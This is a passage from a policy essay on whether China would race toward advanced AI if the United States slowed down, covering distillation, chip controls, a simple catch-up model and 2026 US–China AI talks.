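The US government could order American companies to slow down together, which would avoid the antitrust problem. The usual objection in Washington is that China would not slow down. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Vice President Vance's worry that Americans who paused for safety could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement about military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

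In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that some supporters of racing think it is worthwhile even if it provokes China, but that supporters more often say China would race anyway. Only the second group needs the independence premise, because the first accepts that China responds and holds that the payoffs still make racing worthwhile.

### What China's leaders seem to want

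Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of anything like a Manhattan Project. The government was instead promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, through its AI+ Initiative, to help China move away from low-cost exports. The two researchers thought American companies were racing one another and using the fear of China to argue against regulation.

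Mateusz read the evidence similarly in early 2025, and added that the Chinese Communist Party had not clearly said whether it would pursue AI that could dominate the world. He also cited the journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticized the congressional commission on China for recommending an American Manhattan Project for AGI without giving evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

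This is fairly good evidence about the Chinese government's public priorities, but weaker evidence about what China might be doing in secret or what Chinese companies intend. Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025. Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, designed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies like these may race whether or not Beijing has set AGI as a goal.

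Evidence from 2026 mostly fits the view that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found the government encouraging cheaper, smaller models that manufacturers could easily use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under license, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought everything depended on it, would probably buy the best chips it could get in the meantime. But the low orders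 may partly reflect Chinese companies' ability to rent better chips abroad.

Chinese military researchers, however, have trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). That shows interest in particular military uses, which a country could have without seeking AGI. A bigger problem for the 2025 assessment is that it depended partly on Chinese advisers doubting that AGI was near. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and Chinese advisers can see this too.

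### Why a rival that isn't racing doesn't settle the matter

If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, American companies were racing in 2025 and China was not. In that case, China was neither a fixed rival nor a quick matching one, because both kinds race when the other side does. It would have to be a replacing rival, one that never races, or one that responds slowly.

This can strengthen the case for racing. The chance that China races is *r* if the United States races and *q* if it holds back. If *r* is only 0.3, racing is the better choice in the original prisoner's dilemma whatever *q* is, because the United States would probably be racing alone. In the trust dilemma, holding back is better if *q* is below 0.52.

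China's lack of interest in AGI is therefore a reason for restraint mainly for people who would rather nobody had the technology than be the only ones to have it, as many Manhattan Project scientists felt about the bomb. It also weakens the case for racing for anyone who supports it only out of fear that China will get there first. If China would never race, holding back lowers the United States' payoff by just 1, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

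Racing is hardest to defend if China responds slowly. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern supposes that the United States wins easily because nobody else is racing, and reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then sees that AGI is possible, learns much about how to build it, and starts a crash program, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. During its lead, the United States could sabotage Chinese projects, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks people who favor racing seldom say which they intend.

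A low *r* in 2025 may therefore only mean that China had not responded yet. A one-year lead is worth much less if winning it starts a race that would not otherwise have happened, unless the leader can use that year to make its advantage permanent.

### How American progress speeds up Chinese progress

American actions can affect how fast China progresses, even if they have no effect on how hard China tries. A *spillover* is a gain that rivals get from a developer's progress, and Chinese developers can get spillovers from American companies in several ways.

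The simplest way one developer's progress helps its rivals is by showing them that an approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson point out that the release showed competitors the approach could succeed at scale. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Published research and freely downloadable models give rivals more to build on. DeepSeek, for example, built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama.

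Chinese developers also learn from American models directly, through *distillation*. A developer sends questions to a powerful "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers, and trains a smaller "student" model on them. In 2024, according to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation saves computing power because the teacher generates each answer once and the developer can reuse it many times. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation using more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Arbel and Tokson.

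Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips in overseas data centers, which let them use chips they could not import. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for large amounts of such computing power.

The Business Times has the best evidence that losing this help slows Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. These reports come from anonymous sources, and they concern the effects of the United States restricting access rather than slowing its own development.

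### How much China could do on its own

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Their view has some support. Four days after the chip rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says can match models with two to three trillion because of a new design. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems with much less computing power, though Moonshot was also accused of distillation and of using restricted chips to build it. Ideas also flow from China to the United States. Meta reportedly set up engineering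 "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do, so a developer that relied on it alone would always be behind.

A simple model shows why the share of Chinese progress that comes from spillovers matters. Measure progress in years at the current American pace, so that the American speed is 1. Suppose that Chinese developers would move at 0.6 if they had nothing to copy, and that they also gain more from copying the further behind they are:

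China's speed = 0.6 + 0.5 × gap

The gap stops changing when China moves as fast as the United States, which happens when China is 0.8 years of progress behind. If the United States then changes its speed, the gap moves to a new level:

| American speed | China's eventual speed | Eventual American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | None, since China overtakes after about a year |

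If the United States slows by 20 percent, China eventually slows by 20 percent too, because it has less to copy, even though it is trying just as hard. The claim that China will race anyway can therefore be true of its effort without being true of its speed. The United States loses half its lead by slowing this much. If it stops altogether, China passes it and continues alone at a speed of 0.6.

The dispute about distillation is about the 0.6, the rate at which China could progress by itself. If that rate were only 0.3 and China copied more, it would take about 16 months to close the same starting gap with a stationary United States. If the rate were 0.9 and China copied less, it would take 10 months. After catching up, China would progress three times as fast in the second case as in the first. The dispute therefore matters much more if the United States halts permanently than if it pauses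 for a few months.

Blocking distillation widens the American lead and makes China's speed less dependent on America's. If American companies halved the rate at which Chinese developers gain from copying, the lead at full speed would grow from 0.8 to 1.6. If they stopped all copying, China would move at 0.6 whatever the United States did. The independence premise would then be true of China's speed as well, but the United States would also have more room to slow down without falling behind.

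Some spillovers are unavoidable, because a company that releases a product reveals what is possible. A company that keeps its best models internal reveals less, though Arbel and Tokson warn that privately owned data centers are easier targets for spies than classified nuclear facilities.

An American slowdown could even help China by freeing up computing power. If American developers needed less of it, overseas data centers could rent their spare chips to Chinese companies more cheaply. The November rule limits this, so chip controls make it less likely that a slowdown would just move work from the United States to China.

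### How Beijing has responded to controls and talks

Arbel and Tokson argue, much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, that talk of a race can create one. This is plausible, but Arbel and Tokson don't identify a Chinese decision that American rhetoric caused. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's finding counts slightly against the claim, because China still had no visible crash program several years after the Biden administration restricted chip exports, reportedly partly to secure a lead in AGI.

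China's responses to the chip controls are easier to see. Companies made up for the chips the United States withheld by renting chips abroad, distilling American models and designing models that needed less computing power, while the country worked on its own chips. But these are responses to pressure, and China might still answer a concession with one of its own. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that some American experts think the controls have made cooperation on AI safety harder.

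Talks between the two governments went further in 2026 than their rhetoric might suggest. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials complained about distillation. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where China's State Council wrote "AI".

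In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

None of this required either country to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, which is compatible with almost any pace of development. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are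 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The agreements show that China will join in steps that require it to give up little, as rivals often did during the Cold War.

Beijing also had other reasons to talk. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, thought after an earlier summit in May that China wanted more time and hoped to avoid new tariffs and export controls (CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026)). But the Commerce Department announced the chip rental restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China still accepted the statement on military AI, which is modest evidence that its interest in AI safety talks is not just a way of bargaining for chips, although tariffs were still under negotiation.

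The United States has never slowed AI development through national policy, so there is no direct evidence of how China would respond if it did. China's conduct so far is evidence about *r*. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic were too short, and the last of them too recent, to provide much evidence about *q*.

### Slowing within the lead, or pausing to find out

Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that the United States can still slow down. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead. He also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and has since welcomed the incident channel. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that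 nobody could build AI safely, so he does not think racing is right in all circumstances.

In the model above, his plan amounts to choosing an American speed between 0.6 and 1. The United States keeps some lead at any speed in that range, and tighter controls on chips and distillation widen the lead it can use to slow down. But if China can reach 0.9 on its own, the United States has hardly any room to slow down.

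The AI Futures Project thinks this isn't enough. Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence. The United States would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

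Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States may have a long enough lead to take that time. If it takes ten years, only an agreement with China can provide the time, however small the chance of getting one.

The plan to pause first also depends on whether the United States could recover if China didn't follow. In the model, a six-month pause cuts the lead from 0.8 to about 0.36. If the United States then resumes at full speed, the lead grows back to about 0.53 after a year, because China has less to copy when it is close behind. But if China responds to the pause by permanently raising its own speed from 0.6 to 0.9, the lead falls to about 0.22 and never recovers. The main danger of a trial pause is therefore that it provokes a lasting increase in Chinese effort, which does much more harm than six months of ordinary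 catching up.

Chinese officials might also misread a pause. They might suspect that American companies were continuing in secret, just as Sakharov thought Soviet leaders might have seen an American promise not to build the hydrogen bomb as a trick. Or they might conclude that the companies had run into technical trouble. An American law that applied to every developer and allowed inspections would be more convincing than an announcement, because the government could not quietly reverse it.

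Others think there is no point in asking. Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Someone who is certain that China will race, and thinks being left behind is worse than a mutual race, has no reason to pause. The AI Futures Project largely agrees about what to do if China is determined to race, but it wants to find out first and thinks the United States can do so without unacceptable risk.

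A separate objection is that nobody could verify a treaty. If that is right, each government would fear that the other was cheating, even if both wanted to slow down. Amodei lists verification among the main difficulties of coordinating with authoritarian governments. One possible answer is to use evaluators with employee-like access, whom he has invited into Anthropic, but each country would have to let them into its own companies and trust their reports on the other's.

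Chip policy also affects verification. If Chinese companies run their largest training projects on rented chips in Malaysia or elsewhere, the owner of the data center can see how many chips they are using. An inspector would probably find it harder to count chips that China had made and installed at home. So controls that push China toward its own chips may preserve the American lead in the short run but make a later agreement harder to verify.

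### What would show which kind of rival China is

China's response to a visible American slowdown would be the best evidence, but some other facts would help before then.

| Kind of rival | After an American slowdown, China would | Earlier evidence would include |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keep to the spending and training schedule it already had | A large state AGI program that began for China's own reasons |
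| Matching | Postpone its largest training runs or accept inspected limits | A state program that began in response to an American one |
| Replacing | Add money, bring training runs forward and recruit American researchers | Internal plans to take the lead if the United States stopped |
| Never races | Continue to put the use of AI ahead of AGI | No crash program even after a major American breakthrough |

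Orders for H200 chips may soon provide a small test of whether China is racing. If the rental rule works, Chinese companies can no longer easily get better chips abroad. If they still order few H200s, that would suggest Beijing puts self-sufficiency ahead of speed, which would be odd for a government in a desperate race. A surge in orders would fit a race better, though companies might simply need the chips to serve customers.

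China's spending, chips and staff are better evidence of how it responds to an American pause than the quality of its models. If its next leading model came out six months late after a pause, officials in Beijing might have decided to slow down, or Chinese developers might have had less to copy. Only in the first case would the delay be evidence that China slows down when the United States does.
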